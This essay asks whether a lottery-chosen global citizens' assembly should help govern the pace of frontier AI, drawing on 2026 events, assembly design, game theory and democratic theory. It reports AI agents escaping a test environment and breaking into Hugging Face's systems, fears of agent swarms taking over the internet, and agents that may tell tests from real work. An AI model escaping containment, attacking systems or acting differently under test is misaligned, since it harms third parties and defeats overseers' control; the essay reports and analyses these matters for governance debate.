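# Should a global citizens' assembly chosen by lottery have a say in frontier AI development?

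## The proposal and the events behind it

A global citizens' assembly on artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed public body of people, chosen by lottery from the world's population, who would help decide how the most powerful AI systems are developed. Members would hear evidence, discuss it with the help of facilitators and give a joint answer. Several political theorists and campaigners have proposed versions of the idea. As of December 2026, no such body appears to hold formal power over AI.

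Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and its first minister of digital affairs, made the proposal discussed here in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in the magazine Noema on 23 September 2026. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Landemore and Tang want an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would help with pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping them. They think rivals would slow down together if each could trust the others to do the same, and that this trust requires a witness all the rivals believe.

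Such a body could also consider the terms on which companies build and use frontier AI, such as safety requirements, forbidden uses and how the gains are shared. A month earlier, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had listed similar questions for the public: what people want the technology to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it.

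At present, company executives decide when to train and release new models. Governments have limited influence on those decisions, as when the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. In an opinion piece for Eunews, the campaign group Eumans objects that the technology is being developed on terms set "almost entirely by a handful of companies and two governments", and that no one in the contest represents the public. This objection is strongest for people outside the United States and China. American voters can at least replace their government, but Kenyans and Brazilians, who will be affected by the same systems, have no vote in either country.

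### From the July incident to the December milestones

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same month more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 17 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". Landemore replied in an August essay, pointing out that the signatories had called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI and had mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

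People inside the companies were also asking for restraint. According to Landemore and Tang, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to back an international slowdown in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". One commenter, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, guessed that the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction was about 40%. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Eumans, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a rival, but he worried that the pressure of the race pushes teams to skip steps in oversight.

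Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown a swarm of agents pursuing targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. His plan had three steps:

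1. Companies give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that someone independent can check their safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree, with government help, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on alignment (the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. His three steps, though, involve only companies, evaluators and governments.

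Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours that "we need to pace the frontier" and matched the pledge on evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Governments were less receptive, judging by press reports that Eumans collected. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and the White House science adviser David Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry warned that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, partly in response to Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips out of China. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, took the warnings more seriously and offered to work with like-minded countries on testing and early warning. But she also said Europe needed far more computing capacity to "stay in the race".

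Landemore and Tang's essay came out eleven days after Amodei's. Within a week, the US and Chinese governments had taken a small step. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue between the two countries (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

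Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a law built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him attributing the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment and denying that any incident caused it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller-scale research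 continued and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security by January. Hours after the essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans.

The delay weakens one argument for an assembly, that companies cannot slow down without help, because Anthropic slowed down alone, though only for weeks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. Anthropic also set the standard itself, judged that it had not met it and will judge when it has, and nobody outside the company had a vote in the decision to delay.

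On 3 December White House officials met the signatories of the AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review its compliance.

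### How a citizens' assembly runs

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to mirror a population. Its members hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations or decisions. Filling public bodies by lottery is called sortition, and ancient Athens filled many of its offices this way. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, published by DemocracyNext, a non-profit institute that advises governments on the method, cites a count of 733 citizens' assemblies and similar processes between 1986 and October 2023. The count comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

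Suppose a national government decides to ask 100 residents whether a company should need a licence before it trains a very large AI model. It begins with a mandate, a written statement of the question and how much power the answer will have. The government promises to accept each recommendation or explain publicly why not, which is known as a duty to respond.

An organiser independent of the government then posts 20,000 invitation letters to random addresses. Eight hundred people volunteer and state their age, sex, region and education. Of these, 480 (60%) have a university degree, compared with 35% of the country's adults. To correct this, the organiser holds a second lottery with quotas, reserving 35 seats for graduates and 65 for everyone else. A volunteer with a degree therefore has about a 7% chance of being chosen (35 in 480), compared with about 20% (65 in 320) for one without. The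 organiser applies similar quotas for age, sex and region in the same lottery. Quotas correct only for traits the organiser measures, so if people who distrust the government throw the letter away, they will still be underrepresented.

The 100 members meet over five weekends and receive pay and childcare. During the first two, they hear from and question an engineer from an AI company, a safety researcher, a trade unionist and a civil-liberties lawyer, and they ask for more witnesses if they think a side is missing. For the next two weekends, they work at tables of about eight, each with a facilitator who makes sure everyone gets to speak and offers no opinion on licences. The tables draft recommendations, swap drafts and amend them.

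On the last weekend, the members vote in secret on each recommendation, which needs 75 votes to pass under a rule set at the start. A licence for the largest models passes with 82 votes, while a ban on selling them to foreign governments fails with 58. The report gives both results and the reasons of those who lost. The members go home six months after the letters went out, and the government then has to respond.

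### What sets it apart from other ways of asking

An opinion poll also questions a random sample, but it records what people think when the pollster calls, and many of them will never have heard of pretraining. Frazier (2026) says in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls offer only broad indicators of how the public may judge different proposals. A deliberative poll comes closer to an assembly because organisers survey a random sample, let its members study and discuss the question, and then survey them again. The result is still a set of individual answers to a questionnaire, whereas assembly members write their own proposals and can reject the question's framing.

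Every voter may take part in a referendum, which gives the result an authority that an assembly of 100 people lacks. But voters choose between options that others have drafted, and nobody makes sure voters have studied them. The two methods can work together. Irish governments put marriage equality and abortion to citizens' assemblies, and referendums on both then passed and changed the constitution.

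The contrast with an elected parliament is the most contested. The Hungarian news site Qubit set out the case against elections in *Létezik demokrácia választás nélkül?* (2026) ("Is there democracy without elections?"), which draws on a podcast with Landemore and Terry Bouricius, a former Vermont legislator. Bouricius argues that campaigns favour narcissists and people willing to lie, and that running for office takes spare time, money and connections that most people lack. Voters have little reason to study policy when one ballot almost never decides the result. A lottery removes the campaign, but it also removes the voters' power to dismiss a representative who has served them badly, which many people regard as the point of elections.

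Members of an expert panel are chosen for their knowledge. The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 researchers on AI, which all 193 member states established by resolution and which released its first assessment on 1 July 2026 (Finlay, 2026, *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*). Such a panel can estimate how likely a danger is, but expertise in machine learning does not settle how much of that danger people should accept in exchange for faster medical research. A citizens' assembly would call such experts as witnesses, but only its members would vote.

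### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a global citizens' assembly is older than the current worry about AI. In *Toward a Deliberative Global Citizens' Assembly* (2011), the political scientists John Dryzek, André Bächtiger and Karolina Milewicz proposed an assembly of randomly selected citizens as an alternative to an elected world parliament. In 2021 organisers tried out a global assembly on climate change, online and on the sidelines of that year's UN climate conference. Meta ran online deliberations in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries about harassment on its virtual-reality platform.

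Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) applied the idea to AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, published in Fortune magazine that June. A month earlier, Altman and the psychologist Gary Marcus had told Congress that the United States needed an AI regulator similar to its drug agency. Neither had mentioned the public. Landemore, Sorota and Tang imagined a global assembly that would agree on the boundaries of AI and draft a universal bill of rights to guide its development, with local assemblies to turn the results into policy. The UN would commission the process, and members of earlier assemblies would help govern it, with a balance between the global North and South.

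Others took up the idea. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that a standing global assembly was already being set up, though its first subject would be climate. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants global citizen deliberation and local community assemblies to be at the centre of international AI governance. It launched a white paper in July 2026, around the time of the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, and then submitted recommendations for the next dialogue.

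Landemore's position changed as events unfolded. In August 2026, she still thought a worldwide, in-person process ending in a global assembly would be the right course if the world had a few years. Since it might not, she proposed starting with a quick consultation through the AI companies' chatbots and letting slower assemblies correct the result later. By late September, she and Tang were asking for an assembly on the pace of AI development.

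### Four disputes

The first question is whether the assembly would be legitimate, since nobody would have voted for its members. Supporters reply that a few hundred people who resemble the world's population have a better claim to speak for it than the heads of a few companies. A critic can accept this and still ask why resemblance should give anyone authority over people who never agreed to the lottery, including citizens of democracies that already have parliaments.

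Judging whether a company is training its next model too fast requires understanding what the training involves and what the tests can detect, and specialists disagree about both. If the hard part of pacing is technical, lay members may end up endorsing whichever witness explained things best, but if it is deciding which risks are worth running, they are as well placed as anyone. Most of the disagreement about expertise is over how far an assembly can separate the technical questions from the decisions about risk.

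Capture means that an interested party gains control over a body's agenda, evidence, discussion or conclusions. The risk is immediate because the companies have the money and worldwide reach that a global process needs. Landemore advised a programme in which OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of gathering public input, and her August plan asks company heads to run its first stage. She recognises the risk and wants the UN to guarantee that technology companies do not end up owning a process they began. Governments and the people who choose the witnesses also have interests to protect.

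The remaining issue is time. The invented assembly took six months from the first letter to the vote, with 100 members in a single country. If a body on the same timetable had sent its first letters the day Landemore and Tang published, it would vote in late March 2027. That is more than two months after the earliest date Anthropic could resume pretraining, and just inside the six to twelve months Amodei gave for his swarm.

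## What such a forum could decide, and with what power

Whether six months is too slow depends on what the assembly is for. A body that had to approve every training run would either delay the companies or decide too late, while one that wrote the conditions for training runs two years ahead would have time to spare. People who call for the public to have "a say" rarely specify which role they mean. *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, a manifesto by One Project, which builds tools for participatory democracy, reports that 66% of Americans support citizen panels that help set AI rules, but that description covers both a panel that fills in a questionnaire and one that can halt a training run.

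### Six powers, from weakest to strongest

Consultation is the weakest power such a forum could have. A company or government asks members a question and does as it likes with the answer. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) places consultation at level 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, modelled on the autonomy levels for self-driving cars. At that level, the company or government decides when to consult, chooses the question and interprets the result. The advantage for a global forum is that consultation can start without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic needed no law or treaty to collect principles for its models from about 1,000 Americans in 2023, and it later used one of those principles to train a model it released. But a company or government can also stop consulting members once their answers become inconvenient.

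A duty to respond makes advice more burdensome for the authority, which has to defend each refusal in public. Within one country, a single government promises to respond, and parliament and the press can hold it to that. For a global assembly, it is unclear who would make the promise. The UN secretary-general could promise a reply but cannot delay a training run, and Anthropic can delay only its own. At a minimum, the companies that train frontier models and the governments in Washington and Beijing would have to sign together. If only the willing ones signed, the assembly would get careful replies, but only from people who were already inclined to listen.

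The global AI constitution that Landemore proposed in August relies on reputation instead. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She concedes that many signatories violate it daily. Those who refused to take part would also lose material benefits, such as joint safety research and favourable deals on chips. That threat is stronger against a country that buys its chips abroad than against the United States, which already decides how many chips China may have.

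The assembly could be given the power to set part of another body's agenda. The UN's dialogue on AI governance, where all 193 member states have a seat, could let the assembly choose a few items for each meeting. Citizens' Track on AI, for which the British non-profit Connected by Data acts as interim secretariat, is working towards a link of this kind between citizens and the UN's talks. Governments would lose little by agreeing, because they would still make the decisions. Assembly members could raise matters that neither the companies nor the two leading governments have much reason to raise, such as what Kenya gains from systems built in California. But diplomats could discuss an item for an hour and move on, and the dialogue cannot bind anyone.

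A body that approves or rejects a text has real power over that text but little over anything else. The task is well defined, and members can finish it in a few meetings. But whoever drafts the text decides what goes in it, and a rejection leaves things as they are, which today means that companies set their own pace. A company that wanted no limits could benefit from a treaty so clumsy that members rejected it. Members could not ratify a treaty, but governments could promise to put an approved text into force unless they had a reason from a list fixed beforehand. That is level 2 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. From level 3 upwards, the authority, here the governments, has no veto.

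An assembly with the power to trigger a review could order an inspection but would not decide its findings. For example, after reading a summary of a serious incident, 60 of 100 members could require independent evaluators to examine the company's safeguards and publish their findings within 30 days. Members would have to be in office when the incident happens, so an assembly that disbands after five weekends could not do this. The evaluators would also need access and independence from the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised access, but Landemore and Tang object that evaluators cannot reassure a rival if the companies engage them and define the thresholds they judge by. A trigger can also apply to the authority that convenes a process. At level 4, the authority commits in advance to convene a binding process whenever a stated condition arises, such as a plan to deploy a new model,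 so it can no longer choose a convenient moment.

A veto would let members stop a training run or a release, even if the company was determined to go ahead. Somebody would have to be able to make the company obey, and no world authority can. The American and Chinese governments could each do it at home, but neither has offered to act on the instructions of people chosen by lottery. The veto's scope also matters, because a veto over public releases would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from getting into Hugging Face during a test.

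Even people who want the public in charge sometimes have reason to limit an assembly's power. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a binding process commits everyone to a bad decision if members are badly informed, unrepresentative or open to manipulation. They would also ask whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public has heard of the process and accepts it. A new world assembly would at first be weak on most of these counts. But a convener can grant different powers over different decisions and can let them expire. Ovadya and colleagues mention a process that binds for two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark. A global body could therefore begin with advice and review, and gain binding powers over particular questions once it had run well a few times.

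### The proposals compared

In the title of their September essay, Landemore and Tang promise that the people will set the pace, but their central argument is for a smaller power, that of a witness. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem that game theorists take from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, and any of them can leave at any moment to catch a hare. They would all rather have the stag, so a hunter leaves only when he no longer trusts the others to stay. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one company or country gains by racing on alone.

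Whether a trusted witness can help depends on how each side values the possible outcomes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two rival governments each value a joint slowdown at 4, racing at 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone at 0. A government that thinks its rival will slow down with probability p can expect 4p from slowing down, which beats 3 once p is above 75%. A trusted witness who raises p from 60% to 80% therefore changes the outcome without forcing anyone. Now suppose that racing while the other side slows down is worth 5. Racing is then worth 5p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 2p, which is more than 4p at every possible value of p. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a witness achieves nothing in it because each side wants to race even when it is sure the other will slow down.

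Landemore and Tang think the real situation is the stag hunt, because a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. President Trump seems to think it is the other game. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in September (quoted in Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). If he means it, an assembly with the power to vouch would have to change his mind about the payoffs before its assurances could be useful. It would also depend on the evaluators for everything it vouched for, because its members cannot inspect a data centre themselves.

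One Project would give the public far more power through a Global AI Assembly, or GAIA, in which citizens' assemblies would decide which risks are unacceptable, what purposes AI should serve and how to share the wealth it produces. A technical body would turn those decisions into enforceable standards and answer to the assemblies. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, although that agency answers to its member states. Existing institutions would do most of the enforcement, through regulation, taxes, lawsuits, controls on advanced chips and public shareholdings large enough to carry governing rights in AI companies.

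One Project argues that GAIA could work without China if the democratic states that control the chip supply work together. This conflicts with Landemore and Tang's reasoning. They call "If we slow down, China wins" the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules, and an assembly without China would not answer it. An assembly that relied on a chip embargo against China would also struggle to present itself in Beijing as a neutral witness. A designer probably has to choose between the enforcement One Project wants and the trust on all sides that Landemore and Tang want.

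In 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back within days, Landemore and Tasioulas argued in *We need to democratize AI* that the decision was so easy to reverse partly because the board lacked legitimacy, by which they meant the authority to issue binding orders. Four people had made the decision and explained it only in the vaguest terms. Landemore and Tasioulas wanted citizens' assemblies to hold AI companies to account. OpenAI's overseers are still appointed. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company, has a Safety and Security Committee with authority over safety practices across OpenAI, and recently added the safety researcher Paul Christiano to it. An assembly working alongside that committee could demand reasons for its decisions and publish a judgement on them. If the assembly replaced the committee, it would have to make those decisions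 itself, some of them within hours, and its orders would still apply only to OpenAI.

The most detailed design is for a national body. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random to be representative, who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three AI constitutions, the documents that set out the values and rules a model should follow, from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Companies could decline, but few would give up that much business, and Frazier expects other large customers to prefer the same standard.

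The council would not write the constitutions, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would influence nearly everything the council saw. CAISI would probably compile and vet the training material. It would assess the drafts for gaps and undue risks, test models trained on them, and call the council back if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Members could reject what they were shown but would find it hard to know what had been left out. Because a constitution governs only how a model behaves, the council would also have no say in how soon a company trains the next one.

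| Proposal | Convener or setting | Members | Question | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landemore and Tang | Independent of AI companies and national governments | People who represent humanity's diversity | The pace of frontier AI | Assurance that rivals can trust |
| Landemore, August plan | Companies at first, the UN for the final assembly | Chatbot users, then assemblies | What AI is for and must never do | Reputation and exclusion from benefits |
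| Landemore and Tasioulas | The governance of AI companies | Citizens' assemblies | The conduct of companies such as OpenAI | Accountability of company leaders |
| One Project | A new international agency | Citizens drawn by lot, from local to global level | Goals, red lines and shared wealth | Binding, through states, regulators and public shareholdings |
| Frazier | The United States, with CAISI | 100 Americans for two years | Which three constitutions qualify | A condition of federal contracts |

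Frazier's council has the most usable power, because a government can attach conditions to its own purchases without anyone else's consent. But the council also covers the fewest people. No proposal with worldwide membership would give its members control of a power that already exists.

### Which work suits an assembly

Governing AI involves at least four kinds of work that make different demands on people: stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing a response in an emergency, and judging afterwards whether the institutions acted properly. Assemblies look well suited to stating values and judging conduct, but badly suited to diagnosing incidents and choosing emergency responses.

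The July break-in shows why specialists, rather than the assembly, should investigate incidents. Someone had to find out immediately how OpenAI's agents had left the test environment, what they had reached at Hugging Face and whether the route was still open. A full account of that route could also help the next attacker. Emergencies leave no time for deliberation, but the assembly could set limits in advance so that officials can act within minutes. For example, it could decide that officials may shut down a company's agents for up to 72 hours without a court order, provided they publish their reasons within a week.

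Lay members seem well suited to stating values. France's Citizens' Convention on Climate took an emissions target and worked out policies to meet it, weighing who would bear the burden. But the risk people will tolerate depends partly on how big they think it is. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for faster medical research might refuse a one-in-a-hundred chance, and AI experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than that. Members can instead set one rule for when evaluators judge a danger remote and a stricter one for when they do not. This works only if members also decide whose estimate counts and what happens when estimates conflict.

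Judging conduct resembles what juries do, and 100 members could assess reasons like those OpenAI's directors gave in 2023. But an assembly reviewing the July incident would depend on the diagnosis, and if OpenAI had written the only account, members would be judging the company on its own testimony. They would also know the outcome, which makes a reasonable risk look reckless. Without a rule that existed before the incident, they could say only that they disapproved. Assemblies are therefore good at review when someone independent has established the facts and an earlier assembly has written down the standard.

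### From "should AI slow down?" to questions members can decide

Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An official could not write a rule from any of these answers, because they don't specify what should slow down, by how much or until when. Amodei thinks democratic countries can slow down only as far as America's lead over China allows, as Eumans notes in Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026).

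An assembly could instead take up three questions:

1. What must a company have shown about its control of existing models before it trains one beyond the next agreed limit?
2. How long a delay in the benefits of AI is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk?
3. If one company or country breaks the limit, when may the others go past it too?

Answering the question about control requires measuring the models' capability, to set the limit, and how well the company can contain them. The members would decide how much proof is enough. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and no agent escapes. The true escape rate could still be as high as 0.3% (3 divided by 1,000, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a million runs would lead to about 3,000 escapes. If the agents can tell a test from real work, the tests are even weaker evidence. Evaluators can explain this to the members in an afternoon. Whether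 0.3% is low enough depends on what an escaped agent could do and what people stand to gain from the next model, and specialists have no special authority on how to weigh one against the other.

To answer the question about delay, members would need estimates of the harm each month would do, for example by making new medicines arrive later, and of how much safety research could be done in that month. Nobody can measure either directly, so members would rely on forecasts with wide ranges. They could settle on six months if most of an expert panel expected that to halve the risk, and on no delay if the panel expected it to make almost no difference. They would also need an estimate of the American lead over China, because a delay longer than that lead would require an agreement with Beijing.

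How to handle breaches depends on how well inspectors can detect them. If inspectors need three months to notice a forbidden training run, a cheat gains three months, and honest companies will want a limit with at least that much margin. Before deciding whether a suspected breach should release the other companies at once or only after an investigation, members would need to know how inspectors track chips and training runs, and how often they would raise a false alarm. Rivals in a stag hunt need this rule settled before they start, because each wonders what happens if the other leaves.

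"Terms" need the same treatment. Asking "Should humanity share the gains?" would produce only agreement. Members could instead decide whether companies above a certain revenue from AI should pay 2% or 10% of it into a public fund, and whether governments or residents should choose how to spend it. One Project proposes a dividend of this kind, with residents deciding on the spending. Terms based on revenue are easier to define than those based on capability, because accountants already know how to measure revenue and nobody has an equally settled measure of capability.

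### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on the ChinaTalk podcast in September that nobody can measure the frontier, though he preferred "pacing" to "pause". If he is right, an assembly might vote for a limit that no one can measure, because its members would have no unit like the tonnes of emissions used for the French members' target.

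Two companies have since offered one. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives every correct fragment a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. Better predictions lower the perplexity, so a probability of 1/4 gives a perplexity of 4.

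In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published his company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models to a particular standard. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He considers loss excellent for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks a complete pacing regime would have to make up for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Importantly, loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

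Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they were released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. An assembly that had set a limit on loss alone in 2023 would therefore have seen little change at the frontier over that period. Pretraining then improved sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz also warns that loss scores are hard to compare across companies, because they cut text into fragments in different ways and train on different data.

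The older candidates, computing power and benchmark scores, also have problems. Regulators could cap computing power, which is easier to count. But Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, points out that better algorithms have greatly reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. A fixed cap would therefore admit stronger models over time. Benchmark scores are uninformative at both ends of the scale. A model that scores zero may still have some of the ability, and a model near 100% has little room to score higher, however much it improves.

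Lambert's objection is therefore strong against any mandate that sets a speed, such as halving the rate of progress, but weaker against one that sets conditions. For example, evaluators can check whether agents escaped a test environment without first measuring the model's general intelligence. Similarly, Frazier thinks legislation should target outcomes rather than details such as a model's size. Pachocki's limits still need a number, but several imperfect measures together would be harder to evade than one. Assembly members could decide how cautious to be and let a technical body choose the measures, provided it reconvened them when a measure no longer reflected what models could do.

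### How a vague mandate shows in the report

Suppose the UN asked a citizens' assembly of 100 people how humanity should govern the pace of AI, and gave them no further instructions. After five weekends they resolve, by 96 votes to 4, that frontier AI should advance at a responsible pace, with respect for human rights and benefits for all. That majority should worry the organisers, because members who disagree completely about the danger can all vote for this resolution without conceding anything.

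A reader can test a recommendation for a "responsible pace" by asking who would have to act differently because of it. Anthropic could resume pretraining in January or extend its delay until the summer, and describe either choice as responsible. A duty to respond would not help, since every company and government could accept the recommendation in full and carry on as before.

A broad mandate also tends to produce a long list of recommendations, perhaps 80, covering schools, jobs and deepfakes because the members had no reason to leave anything out. Many of the recommendations call on "stakeholders" to act, or ask for a scientific panel when the UN already has one. The members are not to blame for this. If the same 100 people had been asked the question about control, they might have voted 78 to 22 that no company should train a model beyond the next limit until outside evaluators had run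 10,000 escape tests without a failure. That rule is specific enough to divide the members, and a company that started training after 6,000 tests would break it.

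## What would give a lottery-selected forum the right to decide

A company that started training after 6,000 tests could ask why it should obey 78 people who won their seats in a lottery. It did not choose them, and neither did anyone else. Supporters of an assembly can answer with an argument from five premises:

1. Frontier AI affects everyone in the world.
2. People whom a decision affects should have a say in it.
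3. The bodies that now make decisions about frontier AI leave most of those people out.
4. A lottery open to everyone gives each person the same chance of a seat.
5. Having the same chance of a seat as everyone else is a way of having a say.

The last premise is distinct from the one before it, though it sounds like a restatement and so is easy to overlook. Someone can accept that a lottery is perfectly fair and still deny that the people who weren't selected have had any say.

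An assembly could have the right to decide without having the public's trust, and the reverse is also possible. Philosophers who write about legitimacy usually mean the right, while survey researchers measure the trust. A global assembly would need both, because it would have no police to enforce its decisions.

### Decisions that reach people without a vote

The claim that frontier AI affects everyone is more convincing as a claim about risk than about current effects. Today's models barely affect some people, such as a farmer with no electricity. But if a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, as Amodei fears, that farmer could lose access to medicine, fuel and a market for his crops.

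*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) discusses a similar case from Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*. A billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate becomes milder in some countries, while others get worse storms. Texas does not mind, and the federal government is too dysfunctional to notice. People abroad have no democratic way to object, so their governments send spies and, in one case, soldiers. An AI company that trains a dangerous model in California is in much the same position as the billionaire, except that nobody can tell in advance which countries will be worse off.

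Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The idea goes back to the maxim in Justinian's law code that what touches all must be approved by all. Robert Dahl, an American theorist of democracy, thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend voting rights across borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affected them so profoundly.

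In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) argued that giving a vote to the people a decision actually affects is incoherent. Suppose OpenAI asked everyone whom a training run would affect whether it should go ahead. The run might affect the whole world if they voted yes but almost nobody if they voted no, so the organisers would need to know the result before they could list the voters. Goodin therefore included everyone whom any possible outcome could affect. He conceded that, taken seriously, this would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

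Goodin did not think that was feasible. He suggested that international law could instead compensate people for harm caused by decisions made elsewhere. Compensation could work for some effects of AI, such as lost wages, but not for a permanent loss of human control over AI. People facing that kind of harm have a stronger claim to be heard before the decision, because they will have no remedy afterwards.

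*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's broad reading as the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot show where an electorate should end, which was its purpose. A campaigner for an AI assembly can avoid this difficulty by relying on a narrower version of the principle. Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle*, ties inclusion to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. A technology that might end most paid work, or escape human control, affects everyone's essential interests, whereas a town's parking rules hardly affect those of a foreigner.

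The principle still does not specify what kind of say people should have. As Fung and Gray point out, people can influence a decision by speaking at a hearing, by protesting, or through a law that obliges decision makers to consider their interests. Some theorists use the principle only as a warning that a decision harms people who have no influence over it. Others use it as a standard for designing institutions, and Goodin treats it as a foundation of democracy itself. The warning certainly applies to frontier AI. But someone who accepts only this modest version of the principle could respond with a duty to consult, without giving an assembly any power to bind a company.

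Some contributors to Fung and Gray's book doubt that being affected is the right basis for having a say. Anna Stilz argues that giving outsiders influence over a group's decisions can undermine the self-government of people who share values and priorities. On her view, Kenyans might have a right not to be endangered by American companies without having a right to help write American law. Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain without being a citizen, was strongly affected by the Brexit referendum but had no vote in it. She concludes that she deserved some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that sustain the country, and that being affected was not enough by itself.

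Her reasoning suggests another basis for a global say in AI. According to Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, the public must have a say in the use of AI because companies build it out of the public's information. Brazilians whose forum posts helped train a model have contributed to it, whether or not it later affects them. But this argument gives the weakest claim to people who have never been online, who are among the poorest in the world, so they need the argument from risk.

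### Whether the stakes are equal

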